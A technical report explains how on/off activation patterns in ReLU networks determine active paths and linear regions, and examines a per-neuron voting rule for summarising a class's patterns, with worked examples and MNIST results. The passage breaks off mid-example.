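# Neural activation patterns as a summary of the paths a network uses for one class

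## What an activation pattern records and how it relates to paths

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, each the output of a small unit called a neuron. In a widely used design, a neuron is on for a given input if it passes a positive number to the neurons after it, and off if it passes zero. An activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for one input.

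A neuron that is off passes no signal on, so the pattern determines which paths a signal can take through the network. Inputs of the same class tend to produce similar patterns, so researchers have tried to combine the patterns of many inputs, such as images of the digit 3, into a single description of what the network does with that class. They have used these descriptions to explain networks and to prove properties of their outputs.

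The term "neural activation pattern" has two meanings in the literature. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a description of neurons as on or off, while *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) uses it for a group of inputs that produce similar activations in one layer. This report uses the on/off meaning from here on.

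### Neurons, scores and paths

A network's neurons are arranged in an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. The input layer holds the input values, which for a greyscale image are the brightnesses of its pixels. Each neuron after the input layer multiplies every number it receives from the layer before by the weight of that connection, adds up the products, and then adds a number of its own, called the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers are mostly right, and after training they are the same for every input.

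A hidden neuron then applies an activation function to its sum. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. Other authors call these states "active" and "inactive", or describe neurons as open or shut gates. The output layer has one neuron per class and usually no ReLU. Its values are the output scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

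A path is a chain of connections that starts at one input value, passes through exactly one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at an output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, call a path active for an input if every hidden neuron along it is on.

The number of paths to each output is the number of inputs multiplied by the width of every hidden layer. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 paths to each output. For ResNet18, an image classifier of moderate size, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, put the number of paths on the order of 10^53, so nobody can list the active ones. The activation pattern has only one entry per neuron, but it determines which paths are active.

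### A small network worked through

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The first hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the second computes c = ReLU(a − b) and d = ReLU(b − 2). The output score is y = 2c + 3d. The connection from a to d has weight 0, so a does not appear in the formula for d. Counting that connection, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from an input to y. The network's only bias is the −2 in the formula for d.

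At the input (2, 1), the four sums are 2 + 1 = 3, 2 − 1 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 − 2 = −1. So a, b and c are on, d is off, and y = 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 4. With 1 for on and 0 for off, in the order a, b, c, d, the activation pattern is (1, 1, 1, 0).

An active path contributes the input value at its start multiplied by all the weights along it, and an inactive path contributes nothing. The table gives the contributions at (2, 1) and (4, 1). At (4, 1), b rises to 3, d becomes active, and the pattern becomes (1, 1, 1, 1).

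| Path | Product of weights | Contribution at (2, 1) | Contribution at (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → a → c → y | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 | 8 |
| x2 → a → c → y | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 → b → c → y | 1 × (−1) × 2 = −2 | −4 | −8 |
| x2 → b → c → y | (−1) × (−1) × 2 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 → a → d → y | 1 × 0 × 3 = 0 | not active | 0 |
| x2 → a → d → y | 1 × 0 × 3 = 0 | not active | 0 |
| x1 → b → d → y | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 | not active | 12 |
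| x2 → b → d → y | (−1) × 1 × 3 = −3 | not active | −3 |
| bias of d → y | (−2) × 3 = −6 | not active | −6 |
| Sum | | 4 | 7 |

At (2, 1) four of the eight paths are active, and their contributions of 4, 2, −4 and 2 add up to the score of 4. Two of those paths start at x1. One adds 4 and the other subtracts 4, so they cancel, although every neuron on both is on. If x1 rises from 2 to 2.5, the score stays at 4. Someone who looked only at the pattern would see two active paths from x1 to the output and might well conclude, wrongly, that x1 matters to the score at this point. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found such cancellation in trained networks too.

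The cancellation holds only near this input, though. If x1 rises to 4, d becomes active and opens another path from x1, which contributes 12. Two active paths in the last column contribute exactly 0 because one of their weights is 0. The activation pattern records whether a path is active, but not how much it contributes.

### Why the full pattern fixes the active paths and the linear function

The table's sums come out right for a general reason, which a short piece of algebra makes plain. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, start by writing ReLU as a multiplication: ReLU(z) equals z times a switch, where the switch is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is not. Let A, B, C and D be the switches of the four neurons in the small network. Then

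y = 2C(a − b) + 3D(b − 2).

Now replace a by A(x1 + x2) and b by B(x1 − x2), and multiply out:

y = 2AC·x1 + 2AC·x2 − 2BC·x1 + 2BC·x2 + 3BD·x1 − 3BD·x2 − 6D.

Each of the first six terms represents one path and is the product of an input value, the weights along the path, and the switches of the neurons on it. The two paths through the connection of weight 0 have no terms because their products are 0. The product of the switches is 1 only if all of them are 1, which is when the path is active.

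The same substitution works for any number of layers, one layer at a time, and Lim and colleagues do this for the general case. The output of a ReLU network is the sum over all paths of the input value times the weights and switches along the path. A neuron's bias acts like a path that begins at that neuron, with a constant 1 as its input value and the bias as its first weight. This path is active if the neuron and every later hidden neuron on the path are on. The term −6D above is an example. The bias of an output neuron passes through no switch, so it is always present.

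Lakshminarayanan and Singh state the formula for networks without biases. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, include the extra paths for biases. They also cover networks with pooling, which merges neighbouring values, and skip connections, which let a path jump over layers. Their formula does not cover attention, the central operation in transformer networks.

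A full activation pattern gives the state of every hidden neuron, so it sets every switch in the formula and fixes which paths are active. The weights and biases do not change from input to input, so for a given pattern the score is a constant times x1 plus a constant times x2 and so on, plus a final constant. This is a linear function (strictly an affine one, because of the final constant). For the pattern (1, 1, 1, 0), the formula reduces to 2x1 + 2x2 − 2x1 + 2x2, that is, y = 4x2. For (1, 1, 1, 1), it gives y = 3x1 + x2 − 6. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) states the general result that the output is affine around any point near which the pattern does not change.

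The set of inputs that share one full pattern is a linear region. In the small network, the region of (1, 1, 1, 0) is the diagonal strip where x2 > 0 and 0 < x1 − x2 ≤ 2. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that such a region is always convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They call it an activation region and reserve "linear region" for the largest connected zone on which the function has a single slope. The two can differ. For example, the patterns (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) all give y = 0 because c and d are off in each, so their three activation regions merge into one zone. Hanin and Rolnick show that for typical weights most activation regions have different slopes, and the distinction matters little in what follows.

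The pattern has to be full because the second layer's states alone don't determine the function. The input (1, 2) gives a = 3, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 0, so c is on and d is off, as at (2, 1). But b is off, which gives a different function, y = 2x1 + 2x2, and a score of 6.

Even a full pattern does not determine the predicted class, because it fixes only the formula for the scores, and their values still depend on the input. Suppose the small network had a second class whose score was always 5. The inputs (2, 1) and (3, 2) share the pattern (1, 1, 1, 0) but get different predictions. The input (2, 1) scores 4 for the first class, so the network predicts the second class, while (3, 2) scores 8, so the network predicts the first.

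An activation pattern records only whether each neuron is on or off, although the size of the neuron's output contains more information. One reason to leave out the size is a symmetry of ReLU networks that both Gonon and colleagues and Lebeurrier and colleagues describe. If we double the weights into a and halve the weight from a to c, the network still computes the same function. At (2, 1), the output of a rises from 3 to 6, but c, the score, the product of weights along every path and all the on/off states stay the same. So unlike its on/off state, the size of a neuron's output depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. The drawback of recording only on/off states is that b counts as on whether its output is 1 or 0.001.

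Some experimental evidence suggests that the on/off states hold much of what a network learns. Lakshminarayanan and Singh built pairs of networks of identical shape, in which one network supplied the on/off states and the other supplied the weights. They kept the first network fixed and trained the second from random weights. The pair did about as well on new images as an ordinary ReLU network when the on/off states came from a late stage of training, but clearly worse when they came from an early stage. The tests used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The second network still had to learn its own weights, so the result doesn't show that on/off states alone can classify anything.

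### How many patterns occur, and why a class needs a summary

Each neuron has two possible states, so n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this number for the fully specified case in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*. Realistic networks can have tens of thousands of neurons, as Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*.

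Far fewer patterns occur than there are combinations of on and off states, because the states of neurons depend on one another. The four neurons of the small network have 16 combinations, but only eight can occur. If a is off, a − b cannot be positive, so c must be off. If b is off, d must also be off, and if a is on while b is off, c must be on. Limiting the range of inputs reduces the number further. In a four-neuron example, Duong and colleagues restrict one input to values between −2 and 2 and the other to values between −1 and 1, and find that one neuron's sum can then never be negative. Only one state of that neuron needs to be considered, which halves the number of combinations left to examine.

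Hanin and Rolnick estimate that when neurons greatly outnumber input values, a whole network with random starting weights has on average at most about n^k / k! activation patterns, where n is the number of neurons and k the number of input values. (They prove this per unit of volume and argue for the total less formally.) For 96 neurons and two inputs, the estimate is 96² / 2 = 4,608, compared with 2^96, or roughly 8 × 10^28, conceivable on/off combinations. Their 96-neuron networks started near 4,608 patterns. Training changed the number by no more than a small factor, even when the networks had to memorise random labels and more patterns would have helped.

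It is less clear how far this applies to images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and for a network with fewer neurons than inputs, the proven bound is still 2^n. The counts Hanin and Rolnick report for MNIST networks come from lines and flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images, where the counts are again small.

A cruder limit is that a collection of inputs cannot show more patterns than it has members. The MNIST test set contains 980 images of the digit 0, so they can show at most 980 patterns. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) measures how much examples share patterns using a redundancy ratio, (n − m) / n, where n is here the number of examples and m is the number of different patterns among them. If 1,000 images showed 998 patterns, the ratio would be 0.002. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ratio was close to zero for several common types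 of network, so almost every training image had its own pattern.

Patterns are nearly unique in reasonably large trained networks on the kind of data they were trained for. In very narrow networks on MNIST, the ratio was close to 1 because a few neurons cannot produce many patterns. Random inputs to networks trained on MNIST gave a ratio above 0.8, so most of these inputs shared patterns.

Patterns from the same class nevertheless differ in relatively few neurons. He and colleagues tested this by assigning each MNIST image the class of the images with the most similar patterns, without using the pixels or the output scores. This rule classified between 98.6% and 99.5% of images correctly, depending on the network. Grouping the patterns without labels did about as well on four of the five networks but reached only 69.9% on the fifth. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) had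 already found that MNIST images of the same class switch on much more similar sets of neurons than images of different classes do. It used only the last hidden layer, and a few images had patterns that fell among those of the wrong class.

The zeros therefore have hundreds of different patterns with much in common, and a description of the class has to combine them. Combining them loses information, as the small network shows. Suppose (2, 1) and (4, 1) belong to the same class. Their patterns agree on a, b and c but disagree on d, so a description that keeps only what they share leaves d unspecified. Four paths are then certainly active, but four others and the path from the bias may or may not be, so the score could be either 4x2 or 3x1 + x2 − 6.

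## Recording the pattern of each input

We pass each image through a trained network, compare the output of every hidden neuron with a threshold, and store the resulting row of ones and zeros with the image's label and the network's prediction. Before starting, we have to decide which images to run, what to count as one neuron, and how large an output must be to count as on, and each decision changes what the class summary will describe.

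### Which inputs to record

The inputs "of a class" can be those with its label, those the network assigns to it, or only those where label and prediction agree. Geng and colleagues use every training image with the label. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines its patterns by the network's top prediction. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka record a training image's pattern only if the network classified the image correctly.

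The small network from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose again that a second class always scores 5, so the network predicts the first class whenever y is above 5.

| Input | Label | Score y | Prediction | Pattern (a, b, c, d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | first | 8 | first | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| (4, 3) | first | 12 | first | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| (2.5, 0) | first | 1.5 | second | (1, 1, 0, 1) |
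| (1, 2) | second | 6 | first | (1, 0, 1, 0) |

If we select by label, we get the first three inputs. Only a and b have the same state for all three, and both are on. If we select by prediction, we get (3, 2), (4, 3) and (1, 2), and for all three a and c are on and d is off. If we require both, only (3, 2) and (4, 3) remain, and each of the four neurons has the same state for both inputs.

If inputs are selected by label, the summary describes what the network does with members of the class, including those it misclassifies. If they are selected by prediction, it describes what the network does when it predicts the class, correctly or not. Selecting by prediction needs no labels and suits proofs about the network's output. Keeping only inputs whose label and prediction both match the class gives the tidiest summary, but leaves out the network's mistakes.

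On training images the three selections often nearly coincide. For example, a German traffic sign classifier trained by Cheng and colleagues got 99.98% of its training images right, against 96.73% of its validation images (images kept out of training). But if a summary requires a neuron to have the same state for every image, one misclassified image is enough to leave that neuron's state open. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists the treatment of wrongly predicted inputs as an unsettled question for pattern-based methods. Labels are not a perfect guide either. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that fits their description of the digit 1.

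However we select the inputs, we have to hold some back. A summary fits the images it came from partly by construction, so only new images can show how well it describes the class. Cheng and colleagues stored every pattern that correctly classified training images produced in the 40-neuron last hidden layer of their MNIST network. Among validation images, 7.66% produced a pattern that was not in the stored set. For stop signs in the traffic-sign network, the figure was 32.92%, although they recorded only a quarter of the last hidden layer's 84 neurons. Geng and colleagues built a description of the digit 0 that fitted every training image of a 0, but it did not fit 13 of the 980 test images of that digit.

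If we also use held-back images to adjust the summary, we need a third group for the final test. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used validation images to decide how many similar patterns to add to the stored ones. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) finds the patterns differently, by modelling the images of each MNIST class as a Gaussian distribution and computing which patterns are likely under it. It then counts how many test images have one of those patterns. This method also needs test images, because real digits may not follow the Gaussian model.

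### What counts as one neuron

In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives all outputs of the previous layer, the neurons are the obvious thing to record. Most image networks also have convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights across the image. Each set computes one output, called a unit, at each position. A set of weights and its grid of outputs form a channel. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid therefore has 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 units, and we can record either the units or the channels.

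For questions about paths, the unit is the right thing to record. Cheng and colleagues point out that a convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which the missing connections have weight 0. Each unit is therefore an ordinary neuron with its own switch, and a path runs through one unit at one position. The unit states also contain much information about the class. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* recorded them for all channels of a network's last convolutional layer. Classifying MNIST test images by the similarity of these patterns gave 65 errors in 10,000, compared with 52 for the network itself.

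Recording individual units makes the pattern depend on where features appear in the image. If a channel responds to vertical strokes, a stroke on the left switches on one group of its units, and the same stroke further right switches on another. The two images may share no active units in that channel, even though the network has detected the same feature in both.

Reducing a channel to one state removes this disagreement. The simplest rule is to count a channel as on if any of its units is on. Checking whether the average output is above zero gives the same result, because ReLU outputs are never negative and one positive output makes the average positive. With 1,024 positions, almost every channel counts as on under this rule. If each unit were on for 1% of images, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,024 were off would be 0.99^1024, or about 0.003%. Neighbouring units are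 not independent, so the real figure will be higher, but a usable rule probably needs a stricter threshold, such as a minimum share of units that are on.

Any such rule discards the position. We can't tell from the state "on" which of the 1,024 units carried the signal, so we can't determine which paths were active or which linear function the network computed. Channel states can still help describe what the network responds to, but the algebra of the previous section doesn't apply to them.

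### Where "on" begins

For ReLU, the natural threshold is zero. Geng and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) all count a neuron as on if its output is above zero. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) also counts it as on if its sum before ReLU is exactly zero.

He and colleagues assume that no example falls exactly on the boundary, but a unit's sum can be exactly 0 across a whole region of inputs. In the small network, c has the sum a − b and no bias, so its sum is exactly 0 wherever a and b are both off, as at (−2, 1). The same happens when a convolutional layer without biases passes over the black background of an MNIST image, if black pixels enter the network as 0. Counting zero as on would then mark much of the background as on, although the units there output 0.

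*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) mentions another possible threshold, the average of all values that the neuron took during recording. This average has to be computed over all classes together, because with a separate average for each class, the same neuron could be on for an image in one class's records and off for the same image in another's. Some monitors store several value ranges per neuron instead of two states.

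Smooth activation functions make it harder to choose the threshold above which a neuron counts as on. GELU, which is common in transformer networks, multiplies a neuron's sum z by the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. The result has the same sign as z but is rarely exactly zero. A sum of −0.5 gives about −0.154 and a sum of 0.2 gives about 0.116. With a threshold of zero, the first neuron is off and the second is on, even though the first has the larger output in magnitude. No threshold makes "off" mean an output of zero, so the pattern only roughly describes the neurons' outputs and no longer determines which paths are active.

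### How much space the patterns take

On/off states take little storage. Recording 1,024 neurons for each of the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set gives 61,440,000 states, which take about 7.7 megabytes at one bit each. The full outputs, at 32 bits each, would take about 246 megabytes. At one bit each, the 65,536 units of the convolutional layer still need about 492 megabytes, while its 64 channels need less than half a megabyte. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* stored 4,096 states per training image in about 0.5 gigabytes.

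Some summaries don't need the stored patterns. Geng and colleagues keep one counter per neuron and add 1 to it whenever the neuron is on. This saves space, but the counters don't record which neurons were on together, and we would have to run the images again to change the selection.

### What is lost when amounts become on and off

An on/off record leaves out the size of each neuron's output. In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested how much a network depends on these sizes. In one layer of a trained network, they set every positive output to 1 and multiplied the layer by a constant to restore its overall scale. They then measured how many images the network still classified correctly when the later layers used the new values. In a second version, they replaced each output with the number of active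 paths that reach the neuron from the input.

We can do the same to the small network at (2, 1), where a is 3, b is 1, c is 2 and d is 0. If we replace a and b with on/off values and keep their total at 4, both become 2. Then a − b is 0, c switches off, and the score falls from 4 to 0. If we replace the second layer instead, the score stays at 4, because c is the only neuron on and keeps the whole total of 2. How much the score changes depends on whether the next layer uses the differences between activations.

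For the input (4, 1), c is 2 and d is 1. Replacing these with on/off values scaled to the same total gives 1.5 each and a score of 7.5, instead of the correct 7. Jung and colleagues leave out paths through a weight of 0, so four active paths reach c and two reach d. Scaling these counts to the same total gives 2 and 1, and therefore the correct score. This match is a coincidence, because the counts ignore the sizes and signs of the weights.

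Jung and colleagues tested networks with five convolutional layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 90% with on/off values in the first or last convolutional layer, but was lower with them in the layers between. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also dipped in the middle layers, and with on/off values in the last convolutional layer it was close to that of the unchanged network. In VGG16, a deeper network trained on ImageNet, accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer, but using on/off values in the last layer again preserved much of it.

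Path counts did better than on/off values only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they were no better, and in some layers of VGG16 they were worse. Jung and colleagues explain the MNIST result by a correlation between a neuron's path count and the size of its sum before ReLU, but their figures give this little support. The average correlation (where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings) was 0.40 in the second layer but only 0.05 to 0.07 in the third, fourth and fifth.

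They did not retrain anything after the replacement, so they treat their accuracies as a lower bound on the information in the on/off states. Some of the dip in the middle layers may occur only because the later layers had not been trained on such values. Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018) had run a similar test on CIFAR-10 in *SHADE*, but retrained the layers above the replaced one. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

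| Network | Unchanged | First layer replaced | Middle layer replaced | Late layer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers | 64.68 | 61.13 | 62.45 | 64.92 |
| AlexNet type | 83.25 | 82.01 | 82.38 | 82.71 |
| Inception | 91.34 | 90.21 | 90.88 | 91.41 |
| ResNet | 93.24 | 91.99 | 92.09 | 92.67 |

Apart from the fully connected network, the largest loss is 1.25 percentage points, and there is no deep dip in the middle. But Blot and colleagues set the threshold at the average of a neuron's positive values, so their "on" means "strongly on". The test shows that two states per neuron can be enough for one layer at a time, but it doesn't show that zero is the best threshold between them.

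Recording only on/off states seems to lose more accuracy when the classes are harder to tell apart. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* classified images by the similarity of their on/off states and, separately, by the similarity of the units' actual outputs. The networks used maxout, which passes on only the largest value in each small group of units, so a unit counted as "on" if it had that value. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 9.63% with the outputs to 11.36% with the states. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 37.54% to 43.63%.

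In Lakshminarayanan and Singh's paired networks, one network computes the amounts and takes only its on/off states from the other. On CIFAR-10, the best pair reached 79.68% accuracy with states from a trained network, compared with 80.32% for an ordinary network. With states from a random network, accuracy was only about 67%. On MNIST, random states still gave about 96%, so good results on MNIST alone are weak evidence that the recorded states are informative.

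### Errors in recording

Many recording errors spoil the summary without producing an error message. A common one is leaving dropout on. Dropout sets randomly chosen outputs to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one neuron. If the dropout rate is 0.25 and we record after the dropout step, a neuron that is on for every image will appear on for only about 75% of them. The altered outputs also affect later layers.

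| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Dropout left on | The same image gives different patterns on two runs |
| Random cropping or flipping left on | Two runs differ, but agree if we feed in the same prepared image |
| Batch normalisation left in training mode, so that it rescales outputs using the other images in the batch | An image's pattern changes with the images run beside it |
| Pixel values prepared differently from training | Accuracy during recording is usually below the network's known accuracy |
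| Outputs read before ReLU and counted as on if they are not zero | Nearly every neuron is on for every image |
| Labels stored in a different order from the patterns | All classes get nearly the same averages, and stored predictions match labels only at chance level |
| Patterns from different stages of training mixed together | Rerunning some images on the final network gives different patterns |

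Mixing patterns recorded at different stages of training matters most early on. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* found that, on average, a neuron changed state for up to 20% of the images between early passes through the training data, but for less than 5% soon afterwards.

The storage format can also add entries that don't correspond to any neuron. He and colleagues store each pattern in a rectangular grid with one row per layer, and fill the empty places in narrower layers with zeros. This padding is harmless when they compare patterns, because the zeros are the same for every image. But a class summary that counted those places as neurons would show perfect agreement on all of them.

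## Combining patterns by a vote on each neuron

The simplest way to combine the recorded patterns of a class is to count, for each neuron, how many of the class's inputs switch it on. If almost all of them put the neuron in the same state, the class summary records that state. Otherwise it leaves the neuron's state unspecified. Geng and colleagues propose this method in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. The later *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, also by Geng and colleagues, describes it as a vote by the inputs on each neuron's state.

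### The counting rule

The method needs a trained network, the inputs of one class, and an agreement threshold δ (delta), which is a number above 0.5 and at most 1. It has four steps:

1. Give every hidden neuron a counter that starts at 0.
2. Run each input of the class through the network, and add 1 to the counter of every neuron that is on.
3. Divide each counter by the number of inputs. The result is the share of inputs for which the neuron is on.
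4. Mark the neuron on if this share is at least δ, and off if it is at most 1 − δ. In all other cases, mark it with an asterisk.

The resulting row of marks is the class pattern. A neuron marked on or off is a fixed neuron, and one marked with an asterisk is a free neuron. An input matches the class pattern if it puts every fixed neuron in its marked state. The coverage of the pattern is the share of the class's inputs that match it. A false match is an input from another class that matches the pattern.

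The threshold δ has to be above 0.5 because a neuron that is on for exactly half of the inputs would otherwise get both marks. Lowering δ can fix the state of more neurons but never frees one that was already fixed, so every input that matches the pattern for δ = 0.9 also matches the pattern for δ = 0.99. In slides from 2023, Geng and colleagues say that lowering δ excludes more inputs of the class, while raising it lets in more inputs of other classes.

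The effect of a given δ also depends on the size of the class. With fewer than 100 inputs, δ = 0.99 is the same as δ = 1, because one input that differs from the rest makes up more than 1% of the class. At δ = 1, adding inputs can only free more neurons.

### Twenty points and six neurons

Geng and colleagues illustrate the rule with a six-neuron network that correctly classifies 20 points in a plane, ten from each of two classes. The points produce five different patterns, written with + for a neuron that is on and − for one that is off.

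| Class | Pattern | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (+, −, −, +, −, +) | 8 |
| 0 | (+, +, −, +, −, +) | 2 |
| 1 | (+, +, −, −, +, −) | 7 |
| 1 | (−, +, −, −, +, −) | 2 |
| 1 | (+, +, −, −, +, +) | 1 |

For class 1, the six counters end at 8, 10, 0, 0, 10 and 1. Neurons 2 and 5 are on for all ten points, and neurons 3 and 4 are off for all ten, so the vote fixes these four at any threshold. Neuron 6 is on for only one point, so the vote marks it as off when δ is 0.9 or lower. Neuron 1 is on for eight points, so the vote marks it as on when δ is 0.8 or lower.

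| δ | Class pattern for class 1 | Class 1 points that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*, +, −, −, +, *) | 10 |
| 0.9 | (*, +, −, −, +, −) | 9 |
| 0.8 | (+, +, −, −, +, −) | 7 |

Both the 2022 version of the paper and the 2023 conference version mistakenly print a different pattern for class 1, (*, +, −, +, −, *). It marks neuron 4 on and neuron 5 off, the reverse of their states at all ten points of class 1, so none of those points match it. Two points of class 0 match both this pattern and the pattern of their own class, which is (+, *, −, +, −, +) at δ = 1. With the recomputed pattern, the two classes have opposite marks on neurons 4 and 5, so no input can match both. The counting rule is correct, and the misprint affects only the illustration.

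Rounding can cause a different error when a program applies the rule. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 0.9 comes out slightly below 0.1, so neuron 6 fails the test "at most 1 − δ" at δ = 0.9 and is left free. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* uses a safer form of the rule, which compares δ directly with the share of inputs for which the neuron is off.

### Why coverage can fall below δ

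At δ = 0.8, only seven of the ten points match the pattern of class 1. Two points differ from it on neuron 1 and another differs on neuron 6. No neuron exceeds the 20% of differing points that δ allows, but a match requires agreement on every fixed neuron, so all three points do not match.

This result conflicts with the paper's definition. Geng and colleagues define a pattern with threshold δ as one that at least a fraction δ of the class's inputs match, and their slides explain δ the same way. The counting rule guarantees this only at δ = 1. They call the rule approximate and leave more exact ones to future work. So "δ = 0.99" in their results does not guarantee 99% coverage.

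We can bound the coverage from the counters. It is at most the lowest agreement on any fixed neuron, and at least 1 minus the sum of the disagreements on all fixed neurons. In the example, the lower bound is 1 − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.7. The coverage equals this bound because no point disagrees on both neurons.

The lower bound is of little use for a large network. If 751 fixed neurons share the permitted disagreement equally, guaranteeing 99% coverage lets each one disagree with at most 0.01 / 751 of the inputs. In a class of 6,000 images that is 0.08 of an image, so only neurons that have the same state for every image would qualify. A more practical way to satisfy the definition is to fix neurons in order of agreement, measure the coverage after each one, and stop before it falls below the target. The definition alone would not produce a useful pattern, because a pattern with no fixed neurons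 satisfies it for every δ.

### Coverage and false matches on MNIST

Geng and colleagues mined a class pattern for each MNIST digit from the training images, then counted how many of the 10,000 test images matched each pattern. The table shows their counts for the digit 0, which has 980 test images, and the totals for all ten digits. An image that falsely matches two patterns counts twice in the last column.

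| δ | Matches, digit 0 | Coverage, digit 0 | False matches, digit 0 | Coverage, all digits | False matches, all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 967 | 98.7% | 20 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 79.1% | 1 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 38.4% | 0 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 11.3% | 0 | 7.8% | 0 |

The 2022 version of the paper labels these rows 0.00, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, which is the permitted disagreement rather than the required agreement.

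Lowering δ from 1 to 0.99 removes 19 of the digit 0 pattern's 20 false matches, but also 192 correct ones. Lowering it further to 0.95 removes the last false match and another 399 correct ones. δ = 1 is the better choice for describing what the network does with most zeros, and these counts give little reason to go below 0.99. A stricter pattern can still be useful for proofs about every possible matching input, because fewer inputs match it.

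Coverage also varies by digit. With the threshold δ at 0.90, it ranges from 2.7% for the digit 5 to 14.0% for the digit 7.

A false match isn't always a fault of the pattern. Geng and colleagues show 28 test images that match the pattern of a class other than their label at δ = 1, and the network predicts that other class for all 28. They argue that for many of these images a person would doubt the label rather than the prediction. But they selected the images as interesting examples and don't report how many of the 208 false matches are of this kind.

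On CIFAR-10, they used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons and reported that no pattern exists at δ = 1. The counting rule always returns some pattern, so they probably mean that no neuron had the same state for every training image of a class. With more varied images, requiring a unanimous vote can leave no neurons in the pattern.

### What 79% coverage implies

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* reports that the vote at δ = 0.99 fixes 751 neurons for the digit 0, 745 for 1 and 712 for 4 in an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. The pattern for 0 covers 79.50% of the training images of that digit.

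That is far more than we would expect if the neurons disagreed independently. Suppose each of the 751 neurons disagreed with exactly 1% of the images, independently of the others. The chance that an image agreed on all 751 would be 0.99^751, or about 0.05%, so about three of some 6,000 training images would match.

Two factors probably contribute to the difference. First, many of the fixed neurons may be much closer to unanimous than the threshold requires. If disagreements were independent, an average disagreement of about 0.03% per neuron would produce 79.5% coverage. Second, the disagreements may be concentrated in the same images. An unusually shaped zero may switch dozens of neurons into their less common state, while an ordinary zero switches none.

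The number of disagreements per image can distinguish these explanations, but the coverage figure can't. If every neuron disagreed with 1% of the images and all the disagreements fell on the 20.5% of images that don't match, each of those images would differ from the pattern on about 37 neurons on average. If the disagreements were rare and independent, a non-matching image would typically differ on just one. In the second case, the network processes non-matching images almost the same way as matching ones, so we learn little from the fact that they don't match. Storing the number of disagreements for each image is therefore more useful than storing only whether it matches.

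Coverage also falls well below δ on a smaller task. Geng and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 32 neurons to classify tumours from the Wisconsin breast cancer data. At δ = 0.95, the vote fixed 102 neurons for one class, and the resulting pattern covered 78.11% of the training inputs used in the vote. If each neuron had disagreed independently on 5% of those inputs, coverage would have been about 0.5%.

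Some numbers in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* may be unreliable. The paper reports 71.51% coverage of the test images of digit 0, but the earlier count of 775 out of 980 gives 79.1%. Its appendix also has identical rows for different digits.

### What the vote settles about paths

A path passes through only one neuron per hidden layer, so the class pattern describes any single path more reliably than it describes all fixed neurons together. If the pattern marks every hidden neuron on a path as on, the path is active for at least 1 − L(1 − δ) of the inputs used in the vote, where L is the number of hidden layers. With four hidden layers and δ = 0.99, this is 96%. If the pattern marks any neuron on a path as off, the path is inactive for at least 99% of those inputs with the same δ. A path is undecided if at least one of its neurons is free and none is marked off.

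These guarantees hold for each path separately. Different inputs can be exceptions for different paths, so fewer than 96% of the inputs may have all of the listed paths active at once.

At low thresholds, the vote can even describe a combination of paths that no input uses. The small network from the beginning of the report, with neurons a, b, c and d, provides an example. Suppose a class consists of these three inputs:

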